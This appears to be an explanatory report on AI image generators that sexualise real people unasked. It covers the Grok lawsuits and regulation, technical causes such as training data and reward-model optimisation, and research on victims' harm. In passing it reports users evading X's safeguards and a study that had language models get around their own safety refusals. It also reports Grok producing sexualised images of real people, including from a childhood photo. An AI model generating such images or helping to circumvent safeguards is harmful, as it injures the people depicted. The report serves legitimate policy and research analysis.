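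EDRi also says that liability "should not attach simply because a general-purpose system can technically be jailbroken", meaning tricked into ignoring its rules. The final text partly meets this objection, since a provider is liable only if the images are foreseeable and its safeguards inadequate. It still covers some jailbreaks, because providers must take foreseeable circumvention into account. The objection doesn't apply to unrequested nudes, because nobody has tricked the system.

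EDRi also criticises the ban for focusing on identifiable people and body parts when the real issue for adults is consent. The ban does apply only where consent is missing, but a woman whom Grok depicted in a bikini against her will might agree that a list of body parts is a poor way to decide whether she has been wronged. But dropping the list would make the ban far broader, which EDRi doesn't want either.

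Other critics worry that the ban will miss the worst offenders. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, who were depicted in or associated with such material. For eight, all women, a site was hosting manipulated sexual images. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" sites, which put links to nudification tools next to a politician's portrait or biography.

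Shultz and colleagues argue that existing EU rules act only after the harm, rely on victims to report it, and impose their strongest duties on the largest platforms, while most of the material is on small and often offshore sites. They want the EU to enforce the new ban fully and extend it to gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their evidence concerns deliberate abuse, but rules that depend on victims' reports are even less suitable for accidental nudes, because a woman whose friend deleted the birthday card will never know there was anything to report.

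### Consumer protection suits

The United States has no equivalent ban, so states and cities have used consumer protection laws written for dishonest sellers. Baltimore sued xAI in March 2026, alleging that it marketed Grok as a general-purpose assistant without telling people about the risk of sexualised images. Virginia and Oregon have since brought consumer protection suits over Grok. xAI and X dispute responsibility, and X told the two states that users had deliberately evaded its safeguards.

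A deception claim depends on whether a product does what the company said it does, so it doesn't require proof that the company wanted to sexualise anyone. X's reply is weaker here than it would be in a criminal trial. A company that told the public its safeguards were strong may have misled its customers if users could easily get around them, however badly those users behaved.

Many consumer laws also forbid unfair practices. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits don't outweigh that injury. Unrequested sexualisation fits this test better than the images at the centre of the Grok affair. A customer who asks for a headshot can't avoid a nude she has no reason to expect, whereas a man who asks Grok to undress a stranger could have avoided the result by not asking.

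The test works less well when the person in the picture is not the one using the app. Consumer law mainly protects people who buy or use a product, and the woman on the birthday card did neither. State lawyers can often get around this by asking a court for penalties or an order to change the product, without having to identify an injured customer. That might prevent more nude images, but it would not necessarily compensate her.

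### Defects, negligence and Section 230

People who appear in the pictures can also sue on their own behalf. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in a New York state court in January 2026. She alleges that Grok produced sexualised images of her for other users, including one based on a photograph from when she was 14, and that it continued after she objected. Her lawyers argue that Grok is unreasonably dangerous as designed. xAI moved the case to federal court and sued her in Texas, where it says its terms of service require such disputes to be heard. The early dispute was therefore about which court should decide the case, not whether Grok was defective.

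Later that month, a woman using the name Jane Doe filed a proposed class action against xAI in a federal court in California. She alleges that Grok took a photograph she had posted on X, in which she was clothed, and turned it into a revealing one. She makes similar claims of defective design and negligence. Before the case can proceed as a class action, a judge must agree that she can represent other people whose pictures Grok altered.

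Many American courts consider a design defective if it created a foreseeable risk of harm that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. In these cases, the alternative would be a version of Grok that will not undress real people or that checks its pictures before posting them. A negligence claim similarly requires comparing the company's precautions with those a careful company would have taken.

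Companies can argue that misuse by customers is not a defect, and courts accept this up to a point. A kitchen knife is not badly designed because somebody used it to stab a neighbour. But courts have long expected manufacturers to prepare for predictable misuse and accidents. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court rejected the argument that a carmaker need not design for collisions because they are not part of a car's intended use.

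The misuse defence fails completely for unrequested nudes, because the customer used the app exactly as the company intended. St. Clair and Doe are suing over images that other people allegedly requested, which makes their cases harder to win. If they succeed, a customer whose app produced a nude she didn't request should have an even stronger claim that the app was defective. If they lose because users chose the images, that reasoning would not defeat her claim.

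She might still lose for other reasons. Judges disagree about whether software is a "product". In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead, at least where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its chatbots expressed. Many courts are also reluctant to award damages for distress alone, so a woman who deleted the nude and lost no work over it may have little to claim.

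xAI's other likely defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This is why people who are defamed in a social media post can usually sue the person who wrote it but not the platform. A company is not protected for content that it was responsible for creating, even "in part".

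In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses Section 230 protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, but not if it only supplies neutral tools. xAI therefore has good reason to call Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", as it did when it sued one of its users. The argument has some force for requested images, since the user supplied the idea of undressing someone, although Grok still drew the body. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the politicians who wrote Section 230, have said that it should not protect generative AI.

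The argument that the user, not the company, provides the content has almost no force when the user did not request a sexual image. The man with the birthday card supplied a photograph and asked for balloons. The app added the nudity, which was the only objectionable part of the picture, and it is hard to see who provided that part if not the company.

Plaintiffs can also avoid the question by suing over the product's design instead of any particular picture. A federal appeals court accepted this approach in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which parents claimed that a filter displaying a user's speed had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. The court held that Section 230 did not apply, because Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product had nothing to do with publishing other people's messages. A claim that an app should have checked its portraits for nudity is similar.

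### Ofcom's investigation of X

Britain's Online Safety Act regulates platforms more than products. Platforms must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal material, take proportionate steps to prevent this, and remove such material quickly once they know about it. They must prioritise material including intimate images shared without consent.

Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, opened an investigation of X in January 2026 over sexualised images made with Grok. It can fine X up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks before it changed its service. This is much like asking whether a manufacturer tested its product before selling it.

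X's wider record has since come under scrutiny too. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that in October the regulator still had serious concerns about how X handled illegal hate and terrorist content, despite faster moderation. On the same day, Ofcom (2026) published an update on the Grok investigation, nine months after opening it. By then the UK had made it an offence to supply generators of intimate images, and the EU had drafted and passed its ban.

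The investigation also revealed a gap in the Act. In February Ofcom said it could not investigate Grok's separate app and website for creating illegal images, because of the way the Act applies to chatbots. It could act against X because Grok's pictures appeared there as posts that other users could see. The Act's duties on shared content would not apply to a portrait app that sends a nude only to the customer who uploaded the selfie, because other users would not see it.

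Ofcom's newer demands do not change this either. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. These measures start to matter when somebody shares a picture, but an avatar app's customer may be upset by a picture that nobody else sees.

Even on X, the Act is poorly suited to accidental nudes. A platform has to treat a post as illegal content only if it can reasonably infer every element of an offence, including the mental element. For material generated by a bot, the Act refers to the conduct of whoever may be assumed to control the bot. If a user asks Grok for balloons and Grok posts a topless picture, the controller could be the user, who did not intend to share a nude, or xAI, which would say it didn't either. X might then be able to argue that the post was not illegal content,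 at least until somebody had seen it and decided to leave it up.

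## Why image models sexualise people without being asked

An image generator that returns an unrequested nude is usually working normally. Its training made such pictures possible, and it produces them by the same process as its ordinary portraits. Companies nevertheless tend to describe them as freak events. Lensa's maker, for example, blamed "sporadic sexualization" that it said nobody could have built in on purpose. Calling these pictures accidents would be fair if the software had broken down in a way that nobody could foresee.

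The evidence for this is good where the people in the pictures are imaginary, and surprisingly thin where they are real.

### How a face enters the model

The methods for inserting a face differ in how much of the photograph reaches the image model.

Fine-tuning a model on a few selfies, for instance with a LoRA, teaches it to link a previously meaningless word to one person. Any prompt containing the word then produces that person's face. *Diff-PC* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) puts the training time at tens of minutes to several hours per person.

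Adapters are separate networks that turn a face into a list of numbers (an embedding). They are faster because developers train them once, for all faces. *InstantID* (2024) describes one that needs only one photograph. A survey, *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (2025), describes combining a separate face encoder with the user's instructions as the usual design.

The image model may receive very little of the original photograph. The system that Xu and colleagues built first removes the background and then extracts the largest face. One network summarises features such as face shape and skin tone, while another records finer details such as skin texture. The image model receives a combination of the two. If a customer uploads a full-length picture of herself in a winter coat, the model therefore receives information about her face but not about the coat. The likeness score used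 in training also compares only faces, so an image with the right face on an undressed body would score highly.

Editing models such as Google's Nano Banana receive the whole photograph, so they can copy the coat. But they generate a new picture instead of retouching the old one, so they can also change things the user wanted to keep.

### What the photograph leaves out

With any of these methods, the output is a random sample from a probability distribution:

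p(image | face, prompt)

An image model generates a picture by sampling from a probability distribution over possible images, given the customer's face and the prompt. The face makes pictures that look like her more likely, and the prompt does the same for, say, business portraits. Where neither settles what she is wearing or how her body looks, the result depends on what tended to accompany such faces and words in the training pictures. If nudes make up 1% of the distribution, about one output in a hundred will be a nude, even with no error in the calculation.

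In an avatar app, the customer chooses a style but the company writes the prompt. It also decides whether the prompt mentions clothes.

Extending a cropped picture works in the same way, except that the visible part of the photograph takes the place of the face:

p(missing part | visible part, prompt)

If the prompt is empty, only the visible part of the image guides the model. This is probably how a bare midriff got into the broadcast picture of Georgie Purcell.

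Virtual fitting is slightly different because the shopper chooses the garment. But the model has probably learned from pictures in which nearly everyone wearing women's clothes was a woman, which would explain why Google's tool gave breasts to men who tried on women's T-shirts.

Many generators also exaggerate what they have learned. At each step, the software makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and then moves further in the direction of the difference:

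adjusted prediction = prediction without prompt + λ × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

A λ above 1 makes the picture fit the prompt more closely. If the prompt contains the word "woman", it can also strengthen whatever the model associates with women. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) varied the guidance strength on two generators and found that stronger guidance produced more stereotyped pictures of women and men. The developer chooses this setting, usually to make pictures match their prompts better, and the increased stereotyping is a side effect.

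### Pictures from the open web

Early versions of Stable Diffusion, the model that Lensa ran on, learned from pictures in LAION-5B, a collection of 5.86 billion captioned pictures. The non-profit LAION compiled it by taking picture links and their text descriptions from archived web pages. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) calls this collection indiscriminate. Other researchers found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in it.

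Xu and colleagues warn that their face-insertion system may produce nudity if a prompt does not specify clothing. They link this to nude pictures in the training data of SDXL, the version of Stable Diffusion on which they built the system. This is the most direct evidence about inserted faces, but it is a warning from the developers, who do not report how often this happens.

Developers also filter the pictures they collect. LAION used a model called the Aesthetics Predictor to score pictures for beauty, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures that had scored well. Taylor and colleagues compared the roughly 625,000 pictures that scored at least 6.5 with the 1.2 billion or so that scored at least 4.5. In the higher-scoring group, captions mentioned women more often than chance would predict and men less often.

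The selection seems to have favoured pictures of women, but not nudity. When the researchers used the predictor to score paintings from the online collection WikiArt, only 3 of 1,923 nudes (0.2%) scored 6.5 or higher, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits (4.9%). The ratings behind the selection came mainly from English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts.

Removing sexual pictures from a model's training data may not stop it from sexualising people. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested two models, one of which, F-Lite, was trained only on pictures labelled safe for work. The models generated 5,984 images from descriptions of people's appearance, such as "a man with grey hair". Sixty women in the UK, all heavy users of social media, then rated 1,200 of the images on a six-point scale from safe for work to unsafe. About 22% of the ratings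 were in the unsafe half of the scale, and the two models did not differ significantly.

The paper's abstract calls this 22% "explicit content", which is too strong. The question covered sexualised pictures as well as nude ones, and a rating of four out of six does not show that a picture is pornographic. Half of the images also came from longer descriptions by language models, which the researchers had instructed to get around their own safety refusals. However, the ratings of these images did not differ significantly from the rest.

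This also wasn't a clean test of the training data. Outsiders can't check how accurately F-Lite's makers labelled their 80 million pictures, and Stability AI says it had also filtered the data for the other model, Stable Diffusion 3.5. A better experiment would train the same model twice, with and without the sexual pictures. Still, the result is a warning to any company that relies on a "safe" label, because a model can learn to draw bare skin from swimwear advertisements and holiday photographs that few people would label unsafe.

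### What models associate with women

Stable Diffusion uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to process prompts. It therefore associates the word "woman" with the kinds of pictures that tended to have that word in their captions. If those pictures showed more skin than pictures of men did, the images it generates of women probably will too.

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) came across the problem by chance in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, while studying which nationalities and genders Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave to an unspecified "person". They generated 50 front-facing photographs for each of 136 prompts. For women from certain countries, the model's safety filter replaced about 7 to 10 of every 50 pictures with black squares. Pictures of American and European women were mostly headshots, while pictures of Latin American, Mexican,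 Indian and Egyptian women emphasised their breasts and hips.

The researchers then ran the pictures through a detector that scores how likely an image is to be sexual. The average score was 0.26 for women and 0.04 for men. It was 0.77 for women from Venezuela and 0.16 for women from the UK. A score of 0.77 does not mean that 77% of the Venezuelan women were undressed. The exact values are doubtful, because the detector's scores for its five categories are supposed to add up to 1, but for women from Colombia the reported averages for "sexy" and "neutral" alone add up to 1.24. The ranking is more believable, particularly since the filter had already removed some of the most sexual pictures.

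Women from Japan scored only 0.13, which seems odd because the reporter who received so many topless avatars from Lensa has Asian heritage. The prompts may explain the difference. Ghosh and Caliskan asked for front-facing photographs, whereas Lensa sold fantasy and anime styles. Lensa may also have used another version of the model. If the style made the difference, Lensa's own prompts helped produce the topless avatars.

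Chakraborty and colleagues isolated the effect of gender much better. They generated pictures in pairs, starting each pair from the same random noise and changing only the word "man" or "woman" in the prompt, so any difference within a pair must come from that word. They tested four generators on 20 occupations, with 50 pairs for each occupation and another 50 with no occupation. An AI model described the pictures without mentioning gender. From these descriptions, the researchers drew up a fixed list of features before comparing the women with the men, so they could not choose features based on which ones differed.

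When the prompt didn't name a job, the women in the portraits had bare shoulders far more often than the men. The gap was about 0.6, where 1 would mean that every woman and no man had bare shoulders. The gap disappeared when the prompt named a job, because the model then put both women and men in work clothes.

The bare shoulders look like a mild form of the problem that Lensa's customers had, since the prompt did not mention clothes and the model gave the women less clothing. Bare shoulders are not nudity, though, and plenty of women wear sleeveless tops. Encouragingly, naming a job was enough to remove the gap. A business-portrait app whose prompts specify a suit should run a much lower risk than an avatar app that offers "fantasy".

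By contrast, women and men posed alike in plain portraits, but when the prompt named a job, the models showed men working and women smiling at the camera. Most of this layout formed in roughly the first 10% to 25% of the generation steps, when the picture was still mostly noise.

The differences between how women and men were depicted were broadly similar across the four generators, but the occupations with the largest differences varied. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the results of auditing one generator do not carry over to another. A company that builds an app on someone else's model therefore can't rely on published tests of a different model.

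In the ratings that Dinkar and colleagues collected, women generated from neutral descriptions were the least sexualised group, which does not fit the idea that models simply sexualise women. They scored about 0.6 points lower on the six-point scale than men generated from flattering descriptions. Descriptions with a trait that people conventionally consider unattractive, such as a wide nose or frizzy hair, led to more sexualised pictures of both men and women, so the rest of a description can matter as much as the word "woman". Dinkar and colleagues argue that the models objectify people who don't meet beauty standards. Another possibility is that unusual descriptions push a model away from the ordinary, well-dressed portraits it has learned best.

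### Rewarding the more attractive picture

Developers often adjust a model after its basic training so that people like its pictures better. Asking people about every picture would be slow, so developers use a reward model, which scores images for quality or appeal. They can use the scores to choose training pictures, train the generator further, or pick which of several outputs to show the customer.

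Reward models learn to score pictures from people's preferences. PickScore, one of the most widely used, was trained on the choices of anonymous website visitors, who typed prompts and picked the resulting pictures they preferred. If enough of them preferred pictures of women wearing less clothing, PickScore would have learned to score such pictures higher, regardless of the prompt.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested what happens when a generator chases these scores. They used generators that turn random noise into a picture in a single step. For each prompt they generated a picture, scored it, and adjusted the starting noise slightly so as to raise the score. They repeated this 100 times without changing the generator itself. In simplified form, they were looking for

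ε* = the noise ε that maximises R(G(ε, prompt), prompt)

where G is the generator and R is the reward model. The picture before the first adjustment shows what the generator would have produced anyway. The final picture shows what the reward model favours.

The prompts combined a gender, and often one of six ethnic groups, with everyday situations such as eating a pizza, holding a book or riding a horse. None contained anything sexual. The researchers used a classifier to sort each picture into one of four grades of sexual content, and counted every grade above "neutral" as sexual. They also calculated how much of the visible person was bare skin, excluding the face so that close-up portraits would not be mistaken for nudity.

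PickScore had the largest effect, raising the rate of sexual content by an average of 19% for female subjects and 7% for male subjects. In the worst pairing of a reward model with a generator, the rise was 25%. The increase in bare skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men. In some of the researchers' examples, the adjustment gradually undressed the person.

These percentages are percentage points. The researchers scored each picture 1 if it was sexual and 0 if it wasn't, then subtracted the score before the adjustment from the score after it. An average rise of 19% therefore means 19 more sexual pictures in every hundred. A rate that started at 5% would have risen to 24%, whereas a relative increase of 19% would have taken it only to about 6%.

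Neither the test's sensitivity nor its choice of situations easily explains why the rise was so much larger for women. The test was fairly sensitive because it counted even the lowest grade of sexual content, and some situations, such as running on a beach, make swimwear likely. But the men were on the beach too, and the study measured the change from a picture with the same prompt.

Other reward models caused different problems. The LAION predictor, which gave nude paintings such low marks, also raised the rate of sexual content more for women than for men on one of the generators. In a separate test that started with pictures of people from various ethnic groups, a reward model called HPS changed the pictures so much that the researchers' classifier ended up labelling 89% of the non-White people as White.

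The 19 points come from a deliberately strong test, which adjusted the noise 100 times to raise a single reward model's score. They are not the failure rate of any app, and companies rarely disclose which reward models they use or how. Weaker uses can still matter. Suppose that 1% of a generator's pictures are sexualised, and that an app makes four pictures for each request but shows only the one with the highest score. If the reward model always scores a sexualised picture above an ordinary one, the customer will see a sexualised picture in nearly 4% of cases (1 − 0.99^4 ≈ 0.039).

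This cause is the hardest of those discussed here to call an accident. The developer wasn't trying to undress anyone, but it chose to optimise for a score that nobody had checked for this effect. Developers have had less excuse for not knowing about the effect since Abdel Magid and colleagues published their results in April 2026.

### A pack of 50 pictures

Even a small chance of sexualising each picture can affect many customers when an app sells pictures in packs. Suppose a pack contains 50 pictures and each has the same independent chance of being sexualised. If that chance is 1%, the probability that a pack contains at least one sexualised picture is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. If it is 0.1%, the probability is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. At the lower rate, an app that sold 100,000 packs would send at least one such picture to nearly 5,000 customers.

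This calculation assumes that the risk for each picture is independent, which is doubtful because every picture in a pack shows the same face. If 5% of customers had a face and a choice of styles that produced sexualised pictures 20% of the time, and everyone else had no risk, the average would still be 1% per picture. But only about 5% of customers would be affected instead of 39%, and each would receive about ten such pictures.

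The second pattern is closer to what reporters described with Lensa, where some people received many nudes and others few or none. It is also easier to miss. Suppose one customer in twenty received ten nudes and the rest received none. A company that tested its app on 20 employees would have a 36% chance of including nobody from the affected group (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). That chance would be higher if its staff were mostly white men. The company could then truthfully report that it had never seen the app produce a nude.

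The nude image is an accident for the customer who opens the pack, but much less of one for the company, whose choices help determine how often such images appear.

### Tests on real faces

The bias studies described so far all used imaginary people generated from text, not uploaded photographs. Applying their results to a portrait app requires assuming that a woman's face has much the same effect as the word "woman".

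According to the *InstantID* paper, the adapter's face embedding contains information about gender and age, mixed up with other facial features. Some apps, including Lensa, also ask customers for their gender. Xu and colleagues explain that PhotoMaker, another adapter, combines the face with a category such as "man" or "woman". The word's associations can therefore enter the picture even if the user never types it.

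But a face could also lower the risk. Developers usually train adapters on large collections of face photographs, such as pictures of celebrities, and most of the people in them are presumably dressed. That training may make the output more like an ordinary portrait. An editing model that receives the whole photograph can also copy the clothes. Without measurements, it is hard to know which effect is stronger.

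Two large audits from 2026 did use real photographs. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) gave celebrity headshots to six editing models and evaluated about a million results. The instructions were simple, such as changing a hairstyle or adding a hat. The models made about 25 unrequested changes for every 100 instructions, such as turning hair brown when asked only for a bob cut.

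One very poor model raised that average, and the other five made roughly 14 to 28 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. Some of these may not have been real changes. Nair and colleagues used an AI model to record each person's features before and after the edit, and its labels matched those of human annotators only about 80% of the time.

The models made more unrequested changes to men than to women, and more to older faces than to younger ones. This doesn't contradict the studies of sexualisation, because Nair and colleagues counted changes to hair, hats, glasses and the direction of the head, but not changes to clothing or bare skin.

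*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three current editors on 84 real portraits, balanced by ethnic group, gender and age. Each editor was asked to show each person in 20 ways, for example as a doctor, a cleaner or a wheelchair user, and no instruction mentioned skin colour. Of the 5,040 results, 62% to 71% had lighter skin than the original, depending on the editor. The figure was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for White people.

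Those percentages come from AI raters, and people who rated a sample of the pictures saw less change. On a five-point scale where 3 means no change and higher numbers mean lighter skin, the human average was about 3.2, compared with about 3.5 to 3.6 for the AI raters. But the human ratings also differed by ethnic group, in the same direction as the AI ratings.

This is useful evidence about face insertion. A headshot doesn't show the body, so the model has to invent it, but a headshot does show skin colour clearly, and the editors still changed it. Giving a model the whole photograph therefore doesn't guarantee that it will keep what the photograph shows. Seo and colleagues did not measure sexualisation, but an editor that lightens a woman's skin unasked might also lower her neckline.

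The only direct evidence of sexualisation with real faces is still the complaints and reporters' small tests. In the best of these tests, a reporter ran the same selfies through Lensa with the gender switched, much like the paired design in *Strike a POSE*. A proper study would do this with hundreds of volunteers and several apps, and have people rate the pictures without knowing which setting produced them. Volunteers would have to agree in advance that an app may produce nudes of them and that strangers would see the results, which may be why researchers have mostly used images of people who don't exist.

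## What survivor research shows about harm and intent

If the woman on the birthday card finds out about the topless picture, it may comfort her to learn that her friend asked only for balloons. It may also make no difference, because the picture still shows her topless. Research on victims does not settle this. Nearly all of it concerns people who made or shared sexual images deliberately, so applying it to accidents is an inference.

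The inference is safer for some harms than for others, because a few of the harms survivors describe don't depend on anyone having meant to cause them. Psychologists have also tested whether an injury hurts more when someone inflicts it on purpose, though most of their experiments didn't involve images.

### Interviews with survivors

For *'It's Torture for the Soul'*, McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues (2020) interviewed 75 victims of image-based sexual abuse in the UK, Australia and New Zealand. Sixty-seven were women and 51 were under 30.

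The researchers grouped what they heard into five harms. "Social rupture" divides a person's life into before and after the abuse. "Constancy" means that the abuse never quite ends, because the picture may surface again. "Existential threat" is the dread that comes with this. "Isolation" and "constrained liberty" describe people withdrawing from friends or giving up ordinary activities.

McGlynn and colleagues also distinguish the wrong of making or disclosing the image without consent from any harm that follows. They warn against expecting all victims to react alike. A woman who laughs off an accidental nude may therefore still have been wronged, as consent theorists say, even though she has not suffered much harm.

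The interviews show what these harms are like, but not how common they are. Many participants answered Facebook advertisements or came through victim-support organisations, and people who suffered badly are probably more likely to volunteer. *‘Devastating, like it broke me’*, which draws on 25 New Zealand interviews, apparently from the same project, adds that the motives went well beyond malicious former partners seeking revenge. Some participants still called the harm "devastating". This suggests that harm can be severe even when the person who made the image wasn't seeking revenge, though in all of these cases somebody deliberately did the thing that caused the harm.

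Few of those interviews concerned AI. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 15 victims and 10 perpetrators in Australia in June 2024. A recruitment company found the participants through its database, so the study did not rely on people who had already sought help. According to Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers*, the male perpetrators tended to play down the harm and blame the technology for making such pictures so easy to create. Many understood that sexual deepfakes were harmful in general but did not acknowledge the harm they had done themselves.

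These excuses make it harder to believe people whose pictures really are accidents. Flynn and colleagues interpret the excuses using a 1957 theory about how offenders keep a good opinion of themselves, for example by "denying responsibility" and attributing their actions to forces outside their control. The man with the birthday card would truthfully say much the same thing, but his friend has no easy way to know that he isn't lying.

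*There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, October 2026), a further study by the same research group, starts by noting that little research has examined whether sexual deepfakes cause harms distinct from those of real intimate images. Read literally, its definition of the abuse includes the topless birthday card, but people who regard what happened to them as a software fault are unlikely to take part in a study of abuse.

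### How many people are affected, and why others do it

Estimates of how many adults have been victims of altered sexual images vary widely. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports a mid-2023 survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, in which 2.2% said somebody had made, shared or threatened to share deepfake pornography of them. Flynn and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the UK that put the figure above 14%.

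Much of this gap probably comes from differences in what the surveys asked. The earlier survey asked about any digitally altered picture that showed the person nude or sexualised, while the ten-country figure counts only deepfake videos. A woman whose avatar app had returned a topless portrait would not have counted in the ten-country survey, because the portrait was a still image. She might not have counted in the earlier one either, since it asked what "someone" had done, and she had uploaded the selfie herself.

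*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) found that almost a quarter of its respondents, in several countries, reported some form of image-based sexual abuse. Threats to share images were the most common form, and altered images were the least common.

In the ten-country survey, 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women said that somebody had created deepfake pornography of them. Yet *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* cites a count in which 99% of pornographic deepfakes targeted women. Both can be right, because the count covers material that exists, while the survey records only what people know about. A Danish woman told Umbach and colleagues that it was hard not to wonder whether you were "a victim yourself without knowing it". Surveys will miss most accidental nudes of other people for the same reason, particularly if the user deletes them.

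*Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a newer survey by Umbach's group that asked people why they had made such images. Of the 7,231 adults surveyed in Australia, the UK and the US, 3.2% admitted to creating, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. Creators mostly said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off, while sharers most often said they did it for fun. Only 22% of creators and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the person's reputation.

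These percentages come from a few hundred people at most, and offenders have good reason to say they were joking. Still, they suggest that much of what researchers classify as deliberate abuse involves no wish to hurt the victim. Such cases are closer to accidents than the phrase "deliberate abuse" implies. Asking perpetrators about their motives can't show whether people targeted as a joke suffer less than people targeted for revenge, which would be useful to know.

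### What changes people's judgements

In vignette studies, people judge short invented cases that differ in one or more details. Researchers can therefore change the maker's purpose while keeping the image the same.

In *Violation of my body* (2024), Natalie Grace Brigham and colleagues asked 315 US adults to imagine that somebody had made a deepfake of them without their consent. The 18 vignettes varied what the deepfake showed, who had made it, and whether it was made to cause harm, to entertain or for sexual pleasure. None described a deepfake made by accident.

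Most participants objected to creating such images, and objected more strongly to sharing them. They judged deepfakes of sexual acts more harshly than other kinds, and their answers varied with their relationship to the maker. Some found it more acceptable to seek out such material than to make it. According to Flynn and colleagues, participants who thought it acceptable to create a deepfake most often said it did no harm.

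The study is less informative about purpose than its design suggests, because its estimates of how much purpose matters average over sexual and non-sexual deepfakes. People could care a lot about the maker's purpose when a deepfake shows someone playing a sport, but not at all when it shows that person having sex.

Sharing has a consistent effect across studies. In *Celebrity status, sex, and variation in psychopathy predicts judgements*, Fido and colleagues ran two vignette studies, with 290 and 364 participants, that distinguished sharing a sexual deepfake from keeping it for private gratification. Participants judged the harm to be greater when the maker shared it.

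The ten-country survey provides some numbers for comparison, but they measure what people thought should be a crime, not how much harm was done. The scale ran from −2 (definitely not a crime) to 2 (definitely a crime).

| Comparison | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|
| Sharing deepfake pornography, compared with viewing it | 0.68 |
| Secretly filming someone, compared with making deepfake pornography | 0.56 |
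| Paying someone to make it, compared with making it oneself | 0.33 |
| Sharing a real image, compared with sharing a deepfake | 0.27 |
| Paying for a deepfake of an ordinary person, compared with one of a celebrity | 0.03 |

The third row is the survey's closest test of intent. Umbach and colleagues suggest that people saw the trouble and expense of commissioning a video as a sign of malice. If so, apparent malice made about half as much difference as going from viewing to sharing. But paying for a video also means that at least one other person sees it, which may explain part of the difference.

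Survey respondents also rated whether people "shouldn't get upset" if someone makes a fake video of them without permission. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7, the averages ranged from 1.4 to 1.8 across the ten countries. The question gave no reason for making the video, and almost all respondents seem to have disagreed without needing one.

Onlookers' judgements of harm are a poor substitute for asking victims. In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) showed 1,925 adults in the US, the UK and Australia computer-generated nudes of people who do not exist, and asked how much the person pictured was harmed. They varied the person's race and gender but not the maker's intent. Participants thought that women were harmed more than men. American participants also thought that creating the image harmed a Black woman less than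 a white or East Asian one, even though the cases were otherwise identical. Onlookers' estimates may also vary with the maker's intent, even if victims' suffering does not.

### Experiments that compare accidents with attacks

The most relevant experiment on accidental harm used electric shocks. In Gray and Wegner (2008), a partner in another room chose whether the participant would judge musical pitch or do a task that involved a shock. The partner chose the shock in the intentional condition, while in the unintentional condition the partner chose the pitch task but the participant got a shock anyway. Participants could see on a screen both what the partner had chosen and what was about to happen, so they expected the shock in both conditions.

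The unintentional shocks resemble the birthday card case, in that one person asks for something harmless and a machine delivers something unpleasant to another person. According to Discover magazine, the 43 participants rated the intentional shocks at 3.62 on average on a seven-point pain scale, and the unintentional ones at 3.00.

So the shock hurt more when the person who chose the task meant to cause it, but most of the pain remained when nobody did. A laboratory shock is brief and private, whereas a nude picture can last for years and reach other people, so the effect of intent may be a different size for pictures. The experiment also depended on participants knowing what their partner had chosen, but the woman on the card sees only the picture. If she wrongly believes that her friend asked for it, she will probably suffer as the victim of an attack would. If a guilty man convinces her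 that it was an accident, she may suffer less, although criminal law would still judge him on what he actually intended.

People who watch others get hurt distinguish more clearly between suffering and blame. In *Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments*, participants judged short scenes in which one person harmed another, either on purpose or by accident. They rated the victim's pain about the same in both cases, at 6.16 when the harm was intentional and 6.38 when it was accidental. But they were much less willing to punish accidental harm, which they rated 3.98, compared with 6.40 for intentional harm.

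In *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, by contrast, perceived harm depended heavily on intent. Black and white participants judged how harmful a case of appropriation was. They were told that the person responsible had good or bad intentions, or were told nothing about intent. The average harm rating was 4.49 for bad intentions, 2.99 for unspecified intentions and 2.32 for good intentions.

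The likely reason is that the two studies involve different kinds of harm. A physical injury hurts regardless of intent, whereas much of the harm in cultural appropriation is disrespect, which people judge partly by intent. A sexualised picture can do both kinds of harm. Colleagues may see a fake nude of a woman whether or not anyone wanted them to, but she will feel treated with contempt only if she thinks someone acted with contempt.

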